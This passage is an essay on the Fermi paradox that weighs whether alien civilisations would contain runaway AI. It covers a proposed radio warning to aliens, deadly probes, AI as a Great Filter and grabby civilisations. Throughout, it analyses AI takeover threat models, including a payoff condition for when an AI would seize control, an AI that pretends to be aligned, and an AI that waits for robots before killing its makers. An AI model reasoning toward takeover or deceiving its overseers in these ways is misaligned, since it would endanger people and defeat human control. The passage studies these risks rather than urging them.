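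Bostrom also thinks the host could care more about how many resources a new AI wants than about what it wants them for. Human values are fairly easy to satisfy, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If AIs that escape control tend to want unlimited resources, the host might prefer us to keep control of ours. This casts doubt on Lane's remark that the threat stays the same when an AI replaces its makers, because an AI that wanted unlimited resources would be a greater threat to its neighbours than its makers had been.

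Bostrom allows for an exception in which most of the host's members are AIs that escaped their makers, and escaped AIs generally end up with the same goal. These members might welcome another escaped AI, however much it consumed, because it would be working towards that goal too. AI watchers would therefore have reason to fear a runaway AI only if its goals conflicted with theirs.

### How a survivor would judge the danger

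A civilisation that survived inventing AI might conclude that it was lucky to escape a great danger, or that the danger was small.

A civilisation's survival alone is poor evidence of how often others lose control of their AI. Whether 1 per cent or 99 per cent of civilisations die this way, every survivor will have kept control of its own. To estimate the fraction, a survivor would have to consider how close it came to failure, or look for ruins and machines elsewhere. A species that found AI easy to control might assume that others would too, and not bother to watch for runaway AI. An AI that had overthrown its makers would know from its own history that control can fail.

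But even an optimist could have reason to watch for runaway AI. The large number of civilisations that undermines the restraint argument also makes containment more worthwhile. If 100 civilisations within reach build AI and each has only a 1 per cent chance of losing control, at least one probably will.

A survivor might still choose not to police others if it trusted its defences to repel a runaway AI at its own borders. Fear is therefore a reason for containment only if attackers have the advantage over defenders. A universalist civilisation would have reason to intervene even if it was safe itself.

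### A warning from Earth

If humans might be being watched, they could try to influence what the watchers do. The economist Wim Naudé recommends accelerating AI development as a precaution, and maintaining economic growth until humans can build advanced AI and expand into the galaxy. If Lane is right, following this advice would give the watchers a reason to act sooner.

In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, James_Miller and avturchin (Alexey Turchin) (2025) propose warning any aliens who may be listening that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. They suggest using existing transmitters, such as those of the Deep Space Network, to beam a short, repeating message at other stars. The proposal was posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025.

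They expect a runaway AI to spread fastest by radio. Turchin and Denkenberger describe how such an attack might work. The AI would send a beacon, along with simple pictures that teach a language, a promise of advanced technology, plans for a computer and a program to run on it. Anyone who followed the instructions would build a copy of the AI. The warning would tell other civilisations not to run or build anything sent from Earth until they had checked that a hostile AI was not in charge.

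James_Miller and avturchin argue that hidden observers who are already nearby would be unlikely to let us create a paperclip maximiser that could consume the galaxy, though they might stop us peacefully or by annihilating us. A warning might persuade them to treat us well.

It might also do the opposite. Baum and colleagues advise against sending messages that show humans expanding rapidly, because universalists might conclude that we endanger others. An announcement that Earth may soon release a machine that would consume the galaxy would be a much stronger reason to attack. James_Miller and avturchin answer the general fear of revealing ourselves by arguing that anyone able to harm us almost certainly knows about Earth already, since its atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. But Lane's watchers would most want to know about AI, and they couldn't learn about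 that from signs of life.

The warning is also intended to deter the AI itself. Imagine an AI deciding whether to seize control of Earth. Let S be the value to the AI of continuing to cooperate, G the value of taking over and spreading unopposed, a the chance of defeating humanity, and w the chance that another civilisation then stops it. If failure is worth nothing to it, a takeover is worthwhile when

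a(1 − w)G > S

A warning could raise w by preparing other civilisations to resist, and lower G by blocking the quickest way to spread. James_Miller and avturchin suggest sending the warning to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, partly because the AI would have to wait five million years for a signal's round trip before concluding that nobody was there. The message would also ask its recipients to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give even a successful AI some reason to keep humans alive.

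They claim only a slight reduction in the chance of a takeover, and even that may be optimistic. A superintelligent AI would know that the senders had no evidence of any listeners, so the broadcast would hardly change its estimate of the chance that listeners existed. Deterrence also depends on how ambitious the AI is. If G is a million times S, an AI with an even chance of defeating humanity would attempt a takeover even if it thought w was 99.9 per cent. The warning would work best on an AI with modest goals, which would be less dangerous anyway.

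Readers of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* on LessWrong doubted that the message would get through. One asked how much energy it would take to broadcast in every direction. The reply was that the beam could target promising places and that advanced civilisations would have larger receivers. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so if a dish 100 metres wide could barely detect the message at 50 light years, a dish in Andromeda would have to be 50,000 times as wide, or 5,000 kilometres across. An advanced civilisation might be able to build one, but a reader asked why it would waste the resources.

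Other readers doubted that the warning would reach anyone who could use it. One thought a civilisation would have only a couple of centuries between discovering radio and either destroying itself or becoming wiser. The proposers agreed that the chance of reaching anyone at the right time was extremely low, but argued that sending messages took few resources and could bring enormous benefits. They calculated that a ship travelling to Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning. One reader pointed out that light would take about that long to cross Andromeda and return, which would leave a galaxy-wide civilisation little time to coordinate. The proposers replied that many places would receive the message and could each prepare independently.

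Another objection was that the warning would be redundant, because a civilisation more advanced than ours would either have a well-controlled AI or be one. The proposers replied that the message could also ask for help, and that it would mark future AIs on Earth as suspect, forcing them to try harder to seem aligned with human wishes. The second benefit is doubtful, because an AI that tries harder to seem aligned may only be harder to catch.

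Help is also unlikely to arrive in time. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that an expanding civilisation has either reached the solar system already or is very unlikely to arrive while humans are vulnerable. They assume that civilisations are a billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, and that humans will be vulnerable for 1,000 years. They put the chance of an arrival in that period at two in a million, though their figures give one in two million. Any watchers able to stop an AI on Earth would therefore almost certainly have to be nearby already, and would have little need of a radio message to learn about it.

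## Runaway machines may already be the cause of the silence

Perhaps the watchers failed, or there never were any. Runaway machines would then have had billions of years to spread or destroy, and could have caused the silence. Machines from one civilisation may have spread through the galaxy and destroyed the others, or civilisations everywhere may have built AIs that destroyed them at home.

### Deadly probes

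The American novelist Fred Saberhagen began publishing his berserker stories in 1963. His berserkers are robotic warships that have outlived both their builders and the enemy in an ancient war and still destroy life wherever they find it. Writers on the Fermi paradox borrowed the name for deadly probes.

David Brin, whose principle of non-exclusiveness underlies the universality objection, set out the scholarly version of the idea in *The Great Silence* (1983). He argued that spacefaring species or their machines should pervade the galaxy, and surveyed the explanations for their absence, looking for one that fitted the observations without requiring every civilisation to behave alike. According to the extract in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), only deadly probes and "ecological holocaust" passed this test. Brin found both "depressing to consider".

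In an ecological holocaust, colonists exhaust the planets they settle and die out, leaving a wasteland behind the advancing frontier. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a survey by Milan Ćirković, objects that the colonists' enormous engineering works should still be visible. The deadly probes explanation is less open to this objection, because the probes' victims die before they can build anything on that scale.

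The survey gives two possible origins for the probes. A malevolent civilisation, which would have to be one of the first in the galaxy, might build them deliberately, or a harmless probe might mutate and pass the fault to its copies. The makers would since have vanished or gone into hiding. The probes might sweep the galaxy for victims or home in on radio signals, which would indicate a young civilisation. Brin, in *Xenology*, credits the second method to Gregory Benford, the novelist who also wrote the warning to *Physics Today*. In Benford's version, a paranoid species fills the galaxy with machines that wait for new radio traffic and then bomb its source.

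The hypothesis survives the universality objection because a single launch of such machines is enough to silence every other civilisation that uses radio, whether it is cautious, reckless or contemplative.

But the hypothesis also has to explain why we haven't seen harmless self-replicating probes, which should have reached us if any of the victims launched them before they died. The hunters may have destroyed these probes. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers mutant probes that no longer recognise the original kind as their own and consume it as raw material. It concludes that such predators cannot resolve the Fermi paradox.

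The standard Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey suggest why. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators, with a, b, c and e as positive constants:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − ey

The two populations balance at x = e/c and y = a/b, neither of which is zero. When prey become scarce, predators starve and the prey recover. Predators that could also feed on asteroids would not starve, so they might wipe out their prey. But the galaxy would then be full of predators, and we would have to explain why we don't see them either.

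### What a century of radio should have brought

People have been broadcasting for about a century. Brin remarks that it is too late to call back the broadcasts of *I Love Lucy*, an American comedy that began in 1951. The signal from its first episode is now about 75 light years away and has passed some 4,000 stars.

Suppose the nearest deadly probe is d light years away and travels at a fraction v of the speed of light. The signal takes d years to reach it, and the probe takes d/v years to arrive, so the attack comes after

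t = d + d/v

If a probe travels at a tenth of the speed of light, t is 11 times d, so only a probe within about nine light years could have reached us by now. The table shows how long the attack would take if different shares of stars had a probe, assuming 10,000 stars within 100 light years.

| Stars with a probe | Typical distance to the nearest | Time from first broadcast to attack |
|---|---|---|
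| All of them | Inside the solar system | A few years at most |
| 1 in 10 | 10 light years | 110 years |
| 1 in 100 | 22 light years | 240 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 light years | 510 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 light years | 1,100 years |

We can rule out the first row, at least for probes that attack as soon as they hear radio. Yet self-replication makes this row the most likely, since a machine that copies itself easily has little reason to leave nine in ten stars unguarded. If the probes are sparse enough that our survival is unsurprising, their victims have centuries to prepare or leave home. Some would presumably escape, and the hypothesis would no longer explain why we see nobody.

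The hunters might have missed our signals. Ordinary radio leakage is extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, though military radar carries much further. This could explain why a probe 20 light years away hasn't noticed us, but not why one in the asteroid belt hasn't. *Fermi's Paradox* allows that a malfunction might spare some pockets of the galaxy, and Earth could be in one.

Probes might also wait for something other than radio, such as starships or advanced AI. In that case, our surviving a century of broadcasting would not be evidence against them. However, such probes would let radio civilisations live for a while, so we might expect to hear some of those civilisations.

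Lane objects to the dark forest hypothesis on the grounds that we are still here. The same objection applies to the idea that probes sweep the galaxy without waiting for a signal. It is weaker than it looks, because only the inhabitants of an untouched planet could consider it.

*Fermi's Paradox* favours a different catastrophe, in which gamma-ray bursts, the most violent explosions known, sterilise large parts of the galaxy and make life start again at roughly the same time everywhere. Like deadly probes, the bursts affect many civilisations at once, but astronomers have observed them and partly understand how they work. If bursts explain the silence, many civilisations should now be emerging together after the last one, but if deadly probes are still operating, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence may have nobody left to find.

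### Would an alien AI attack us?

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Turchin and Denkenberger that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, and adds that it may have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Solving the alignment problem, which means making our AI's goals compatible with our own, would not protect us from an alien AI.

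He gives two reasons to expect hostility. One is that civilisations may race to colonise the galaxy before rivals take its resources. The other is the dark forest hypothesis, which he presents as a game. Earth decides whether to broadcast, and an alien civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. If it strikes, Earth loses 1 and the aliens gain a positive amount, δ, the value of removing a future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens therefore strike if they hear Earth, so Earth does best to keep quiet.

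The result depends on payoffs that leave out the risk of exposure, which Naudé mentions, and anything the aliens might gain by sparing us. He also acknowledges that the whole argument may project human rivalry onto machines. An AI that could learn everything it wanted through remote sensing and make everything it needed at home might have no reason to come here.

Naudé advises accelerating AI because he thinks that without advanced AI humanity may eventually lose to an alien one, whereas with it we would have at least a small chance. But the estimate he cites puts our first meeting with an expanding civilisation about 500 million years away, and an extra century spent making our own AI safe would be one five-millionth of that time. The case for hurrying depends on attackers being much closer, and he has no evidence that any are. He also advises radio silence and avoiding any appearance of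 rapid expansion, which is hard to combine with a policy of growing until we can settle the galaxy.

### An AI sent by radio

An alien AI could attack without sending a probe. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, examines the radio attack described in the previous section, in which the message contains a program and instructions for building a computer to run it. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.)

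The program would not have to be very large. Turchin cites an estimate that a human mind amounts to about a gigabyte, which a transmitter sending 100 bits a second could deliver in two and a half years. Pictures of familiar radio components next to their symbols would teach the recipients to read a circuit diagram. They could then simulate the computer in the diagram on one of their own instead of building it.

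The bait might be a cure for every disease, protection from an invented enemy, or power over other recipients. Turchin thinks rivalry would make the bait work. If one country had the message, others would fear it might run the program first, and would hurry to download it themselves. Once tens of thousands of people had a copy, somebody would probably run it out of curiosity.

The AI would then take over the planet's industry, turn the solar system's material into a transmitter, and send the message on. Turchin estimates that humanity spends about a hundred-millionth of its resources on deliberate messages to aliens. An infected civilisation might spend most of its resources this way, and so send about ten million times as many signals. If there were one infected civilisation for every ten million healthy ones, a signal would be equally likely to come from either kind.

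A signal's advantage over probes grows with distance. Over 100 million light years, a signal would arrive 100 million years before a ship travelling at half the speed of light. No warning could overtake it, so a distant watcher would learn of the attack only when the signal arrived. Containing runaway AI would therefore mean protecting every listener in advance as well as hunting down machines.

But a signal works only if someone receives it. Turchin thinks a civilisation is vulnerable for only a few decades, between building radio telescopes and building an AI able to recognise the trap. Where such civilisations are rare, the attack stalls until another one appears, while a probe can use an uninhabited asteroid. Turchin therefore expects the attack mainly between distant galaxies, or within a galaxy that has many civilisations but where interstellar travel is impractical.

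This kind of runaway AI makes the silence harder to explain because it spreads by attracting attention. Turchin notes that if many such messages were competing, we might see strong signals from many sources, and we do not. An undiscovered transmitter could exist, but it would not explain the absence of other civilisations.

### AI as the Great Filter

Civilisations could also fall silent without an outside attack. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys almost all of them before they can live on several planets.

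Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, bases the argument on AI developing faster than a species can settle other planets. AI improves through computation and data, and can eventually help to improve itself. Settling another planet requires energy, materials, life support and new forms of government, and may take centuries, while superintelligent AI could arrive within decades. A species would therefore face the greatest danger from AI while all its members still lived on one planet.

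The danger begins before AI becomes superintelligent. Rival groups would use it in weapons, and its speed could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. A later superintelligence might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett expects regulation to lag behind because countries have different interests and some would break the rules.

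Living on several planets would help a species, he argues, because if disaster struck one, the others could survive and learn from it. The species could also test advanced AI in isolation. Spreading out would protect it much better from a local war than from a superintelligence that could travel. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected that such an AI would reach a space colony before the people did.

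Garrett puts the typical lifetime of a technical civilisation, L, at 100 to 200 years. He enters this in the Drake equation with optimistic values for the other factors. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and the chances of life, intelligence and technology to another 0.1. The number of civilisations using radio at any one time is then

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

This gives one or two in the whole galaxy. Searches that cover a small patch of sky at a time would almost certainly miss them.

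The short lifetime is an assumption about AI, and the failure to detect anyone shows only that it could be right, as could many other values. Garrett notes that biologists put the chances of life, intelligence and technology many orders of magnitude lower. With their figures, the galaxy would be quiet even if every civilisation lasted a very long time.

L is also an average, so a few long-lived civilisations can dominate it. If 99 per cent of civilisations lasted 150 years and 1 per cent lasted a million, the average would be about 10,000 years and N would be about 100. To explain the silence, Garrett's filter has to end far more than 99 per cent of civilisations early.

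### Why the AI should still be visible

The main objection to Garrett, raised by Lane, is that the AI would still exist after killing its makers. To exterminate a technological species, an AI would have to out-plan it, resist being switched off and act effectively in the physical world. Afterwards it would have the planet's mines, factories and launch sites to itself. It would also be better equipped for interstellar travel than its makers had been, since it would need no air or food, could shut down for a long voyage and could load a copy of its mind into each new machine.

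A runaway AI would probably also try to spread through space, to gain resources and protect itself. If it destroyed the civilisation that built it, it would therefore replace one potential coloniser with a more capable one. We would see no biological civilisations, but we should see the machines that replaced them or find their probes here.

Garrett's own figures make the problem worse. If N is 0.01L, a new technical civilisation appears about once a century, or 50 million times in the last five billion years. If even one in a million of them left behind an AI that spread, there would have been 50 separate expansions, any one of which could have filled the galaxy by now.

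Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be well suited to space exploration and could spread throughout the galaxy. He notes that we see no civilisations using the energy of whole stars or galaxies, and takes this as further evidence of a filter. This is evidence that something stops expansion, but his account of a superintelligence killing its makers does not explain what stops the superintelligence. As Centauri Dreams observes, the activities of a machine culture should show up in our searches too. One of the site's readers thought it illogical that AI would help with space technology but never explore space itself.

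### An AI that stays at home

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that AI may have no drive to expand. Natural selection favoured living things that competed and spread, but it would not shape the machines that come after them, so those machines need not be aggressive or expansionist. Popov reaches a similar conclusion by supposing that a rational AI would see no point in expansion.

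This would work well for an AI that inherited the planet peacefully. It is much less plausible for one that killed its makers, because that AI would then have to ignore everything beyond its own planet. An AI that killed them to avoid being switched off should also worry about rivals at other stars, and one that killed them for their resources should also want the material in the asteroids.

An impatient AI might fit that description. If it discounted the future at 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away would be worth about a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. Its makers could switch it off tomorrow, so it would have good reason to kill them, but a colony that brought no benefit for 10,000 years would be worth practically nothing to it. An AI could therefore kill its makers and still not colonise space, but on Garrett's figures, impatience or some other obstacle would have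 had to prevent colonisation in tens of millions of separate cases.

Natural selection may also return once an AI copies itself. Even at the nearest star, a machine would wait more than eight years for a reply from home, so distant copies would have to make their own decisions and adapt to local materials. They would gradually diverge, and the ones most inclined to spread would leave the most descendants. Rees and Livio's argument therefore holds best for a single AI that never makes an independent copy, because a lack of interest in expansion would be hard to preserve after the first few colonies.

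### An AI that dies with its makers

The silence would be easier to explain if the AI did not survive. An AI might release a lethal virus while it still depended on people to run power stations and replace broken chips. The machines would then stop within months or years of their makers' deaths.

For AI to kill its makers and then die out itself, it has to become able to kill everyone before it can maintain itself. That order is plausible, since making a virus takes far less equipment than running an industrial economy. But a superintelligent AI would surely notice that it needed its makers and would wait until it had robots to replace them. The AIs most likely to die this way are powerful but short-sighted, or ones that people use as weapons.

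Garrett's nuclear war scenario is a better candidate because it doesn't require an AI to have planned the war. The war would destroy the power grid, the chip factories and the people together, leaving nothing that could launch a probe, so the objection about successor machines doesn't apply. The filter would then be a collapse to which AI contributed, and runaway AI would never have existed. Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, also places the filter before civilisations can run an industry in space unaided.

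The time available for such a collapse may be shorter than Garrett assumed. He compared progress in AI with progress towards human settlements in space, but machines could leave a planet long before its people can live elsewhere. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite designed as an orbital data centre, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them. These satellites cannot mine an asteroid or build their own replacements, and the company's plans may not work out. But if AI and space industry grow together, there may be only a brief period when a civilisation's AI can destroy it but cannot yet survive away from the planet.

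A collapse might not be final, either. Brin points out that small mammals survived the disaster that killed the dinosaurs, and some of their descendants became a technological species about 65 million years later. He suggests that if humanity destroyed itself, "mice" could probably give rise to another. A planet that stayed habitable for another billion years might therefore get 15 more attempts. If each had a 99 per cent chance of ending in collapse, there would still be a 14 per cent chance that at least one avoided it. Across millions of planets, some almost certainly would, unless intelligent life rarely arises.

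## There may be nobody to contain anything

If intelligent life hardly ever arises, its absence is enough to explain the silence. There is no need to suppose that civilisations refused to build replicators, policed the galaxy or were destroyed by their own machines. The universality objection does not apply to this explanation, which does not depend on what any civilisation chooses.

### Tipler's conclusion and Wiley's count

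In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981), Tipler drew the conclusion in his title from the absence of probes. He later made the narrower claim that the absence of extraterrestrials from Earth shows there are none in our galactic neighbourhood. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts inconspicuous probes, but even it allows that a single old machine-building civilisation within reach should have left traces here.

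Wiley's estimate of the number of probes in the solar system shows how much the argument depends on the number of civilisations.

| Input | Low | High | Wiley's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societies ever to arise, including colonies | 100,000 | 10 billion | Published estimates of civilisations rarely fall below 10,000, and colonies add at least a factor of ten |
| Fraction that launch probes | 0.1 | 1 | A society needs only a few centuries of technology to build them |
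| Missions per society | 1 | 10 | Long-lived societies repeat projects |
| Fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches | 0.01 | 1 | The low figure is a concession to critics |

The two ends multiply out as

10⁵ × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 100 probes

10¹⁰ × 1 × 10 × 1 = 10¹¹ probes

All four inputs are guesses, but the first, the number of societies, is the least certain. It spans five orders of magnitude, and Wiley took it from other people's guesses. If only one society had ever arisen, the equation would give between 0.001 and 10 probes. With the low values for the other inputs, the galaxy would need 1,000 societies for us to expect even one probe here. Wiley's count is good evidence against a crowded galaxy, but a handful of civilisations could have existed without sending a probe here.

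Sagan expected a crowded galaxy because he thought Earth was probably typical. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, answers that even if civilisations arose in only one galaxy in a billion, their members would still find themselves in a galaxy that had one, so our existence shows that civilisations can arise but not how often they do.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

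Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and nearly two-thirds exceed 100. Most come from choosing one value for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplying. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this method creates the paradox because it treats every guess as certain.

An example with two uncertain factors shows how. In a hypothetical galaxy with ten billion habitable planets, the best guess is that life begins on one in 10,000 of them, and that one in 10,000 planets with life produces a civilisation. The expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

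But nobody knows either factor that well. If each is equally likely to be one in 10, one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, there are nine possible cases. The table gives the expected number of civilisations in each.

| Chance that a living planet produces a civilisation | Life begins on 1 planet in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
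| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The average number of civilisations can be very high even when there is a good chance that there are none. In three of the nine cases the galaxy is almost certainly empty, so the overall chance of an empty galaxy is 31 per cent. Yet the average over all nine cases is 11 million civilisations, because the top left corner dominates it.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did the same with the real Drake equation in two ways. They first drew each factor at random from the values in the literature. They then used their own ranges instead, and updated the result on different kinds of evidence.

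| Basis for the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the literature | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, given no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their own ranges, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The 52 per cent comes mostly from ignorance about the origin of life. Chemists do not know how often life arises from lifeless matter, or whether it needs an ocean or a thin film on hot rock. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord set the middle of their range at one origin per habitable planet, which is generous, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That spread implies a 42 per cent chance that the rate is below one in ten billion planets, before any later step in evolution is considered. A narrower range would give a smaller chance of an empty galaxy,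 and finding a second, independent origin of life in the solar system would rule out most of the low values.

The 99.6 per cent figure needs more care, because it assumes that we would know if anyone had settled here. Lane's hidden watchers would escape notice by design. Start from the 52 per cent, and suppose there is an even chance that any civilisation out there would be hidden from us. The chance that we are alone, given that we see nobody, is then

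0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.5) = 68 per cent

If every civilisation were certain to be hidden, the probability would stay at 52 per cent. The silence can therefore be strong evidence against civilisations that settle openly, but it is hardly any evidence against the hidden kind that the containment argument describes.

Radio silence is weak evidence that no other civilisations exist. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models planets that move at random between no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which they can send and receive signals. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance that we would have picked up a signal in the 65 years or so that we have been able to listen was under 42 per cent. It was under 6 per cent if planets typically take as long as Earth did to reach the Space Age. The model leaves out probes, which could have arrived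 at any time in the past few billion years and still be here.

### Hard steps in evolution

The timing of evolution on Earth provides a separate argument that intelligent life is rare. Humans took more than four billion years to appear, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found it odd that evolution had taken nearly as long as the Sun allows, since nuclear physics sets the lifetime of a star and biology sets the pace of evolution. If evolution usually needed much less time than a star provides, we should have appeared on a young Earth. Carter concluded that it usually needs much more. If he is right, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligent life evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

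Carter proposed that evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. Candidates include the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and human intelligence.

Let T be the time for which a planet stays habitable and a the average time a hard step would take, with a much longer than T. The chance of completing one step is about T/a. The chance of completing n of them in the right order is about

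(T/a)ⁿ / n!

If six steps would each take 50 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for five billion, all six happen on fewer than one planet in 700 million.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same mathematics describes cancer. A cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, each unlikely within a lifetime. But a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and around 40 per cent of people develop cancer.

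On planets that complete all n hard steps within their habitable period T, each step takes about T/(n + 1) on average, however hard it is, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left, which suggests four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate.

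In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps as four (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimated how long each would usually take. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Life's early appearance on Earth does little to change this, because intelligent observers always live on a planet where every necessary step happened in time, however rare that is. But the result depends partly on the initial assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which gives a lot of weight to extremely long times.

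They also allowed that another explanation for the delays could overturn it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggest that Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals or people, and that each appeared once conditions allowed. On this view, humans came late because Earth became habitable for them late, and no step need have been improbable. A step that seems to have happened only once may also have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out. Tipler and John Barrow had recognised that possibility in 1986, when they proposed ten hard steps of their own.

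Mills and colleagues offer a serious alternative to the hard-steps model, though they do not claim to have refuted it. If they are right, many planets like Earth should produce something like humans after a few billion years, and the older ones should have done so long ago. The absence of machines from those older planets would then be as puzzling as ever.

### Grabby civilisations

Hanson and colleagues used hard steps to show why it is puzzling that humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer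 than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity appeared early because civilisations like ours have a deadline. A grabby civilisation expands fast, visibly changes the space it takes and prevents others from arising there. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen early, before grabby civilisations filled the universe.

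The model has three parameters. The first is the power n, which sets how steeply the chance of a civilisation appearing rises with time. Hanson and colleagues estimated it from the number of hard steps in Earth's history and considered values from 3 to 12. The second is how often grabby civilisations appear. They estimated this by treating the present as a typical time for a grabby civilisation to appear, which does not require our descendants to become grabby. The third is the speed of expansion. Slow expanders would appear in our sky as large altered regions, often larger than the full Moon, whereas fast ones would arrive soon after their light. We see no such regions, so Hanson and colleagues inferred a speed above half that of light.

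On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now.

Quiet civilisations, which never become grabby, are harder to see, but the model limits their numbers too. Suppose that one civilisation in every R becomes grabby. The average galaxy in the model has a thousandth as many stars as the Milky Way, so one grabby civilisation for every 10 million average galaxies means one for every 10,000 galaxies like ours. For us to expect even one quiet civilisation in the whole history of our galaxy, R must be about 10,000. For us to expect one that is active now, R must be above ten million, even if quiet civilisations last for a million years. If a reasonable share of civilisations expand, quiet ones must also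 be rare, because otherwise we would see the expanders.

The result cannot settle whether anyone is policing the galaxy, because Hanson and colleagues assume that quiet civilisations do not block grabby ones. Successful containment could itself make R enormous. A single old civilisation could stop every expansion in its region while living among thousands of quiet neighbours, and the sky would look as it does now.

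The model has other critics. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that although the model could explain our empty surroundings, it is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that our part of the universe is not special. If Mills and colleagues are right that there are no hard steps, human earliness is also much less puzzling.

### If nobody could stop an AI made on Earth

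A runaway AI that spread at high speed and rebuilt whatever it reached would count as a grabby civilisation, because the model does not require a civilisation to be biological. If humanity is alone or first, such an AI built on Earth would face no opposition from elsewhere. In the earlier condition for a takeover, a(1 − w)G > S, the chance w that another civilisation stops the AI falls to zero. The prize G is also as large as possible, because nobody else has claimed any of it. The AI could take our galaxy's hundred billion or more stars and, on Hanson and colleagues' figures, up to 30 million galaxies before it met a rival.

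A runaway AI from Earth could also end up controlling later civilisations itself. Barlow compares the average interval between new civilisations in the galaxy with how long each civilisation or its probes last. Probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could explore the galaxy in about ten million years. If the interval is longer than that and the first explorers outlast it, they will know of every later civilisation and can control its growth. Barlow calls this "galactic hegemony". If a runaway AI held that position, later species would live under the kind of control that the containment argument describes.

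Many such species may still evolve. Moore (2022), in a review of Hanson and colleagues' paper, points out that if humans appeared early, plenty of planets should now have life at some intermediate stage. An AI that turned those planets into copies of itself would destroy their biospheres and whatever might have evolved from them. In a galaxy with no other civilisations, the AI would harm this life, the species that might have evolved from it, and our own descendants.

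However, restraint is far more effective if civilisations are rare. A 99 per cent chance that each civilisation refrains is fairly reassuring if there is only one, but hopeless if there are 1,000. If humans are alone, the safety of the galaxy would depend entirely on what they do, and no older civilisation could correct a mistake.

The possibility that we are alone also weakens the case that AI usually destroys its makers. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord took into account that we see no sign of other civilisations, their median estimate of how often life begins fell by as much as 37 orders of magnitude, while their median for how long civilisations last fell by a factor of two at most. If life is rare, the silence is very weak evidence about our chances of surviving AI, which depend on the machines we build.

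### Other galaxies

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's ranges imply a 14 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way but not in the observable universe. In that case, civilisations in other galaxies would be exposed to a runaway AI from Earth and would have a reason to contain it.

Other civilisations would be too far away to stop a runaway AI at the start. A territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies is roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years across at the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use. A civilisation a billion light years away would not see the AI leave Earth until a billion years afterwards. If the AI expanded at half the speed of light, it would arrive another billion years later, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The civilisation would have ample time to prepare a defence, but the AI would hold every galaxy in between by the time it arrived.

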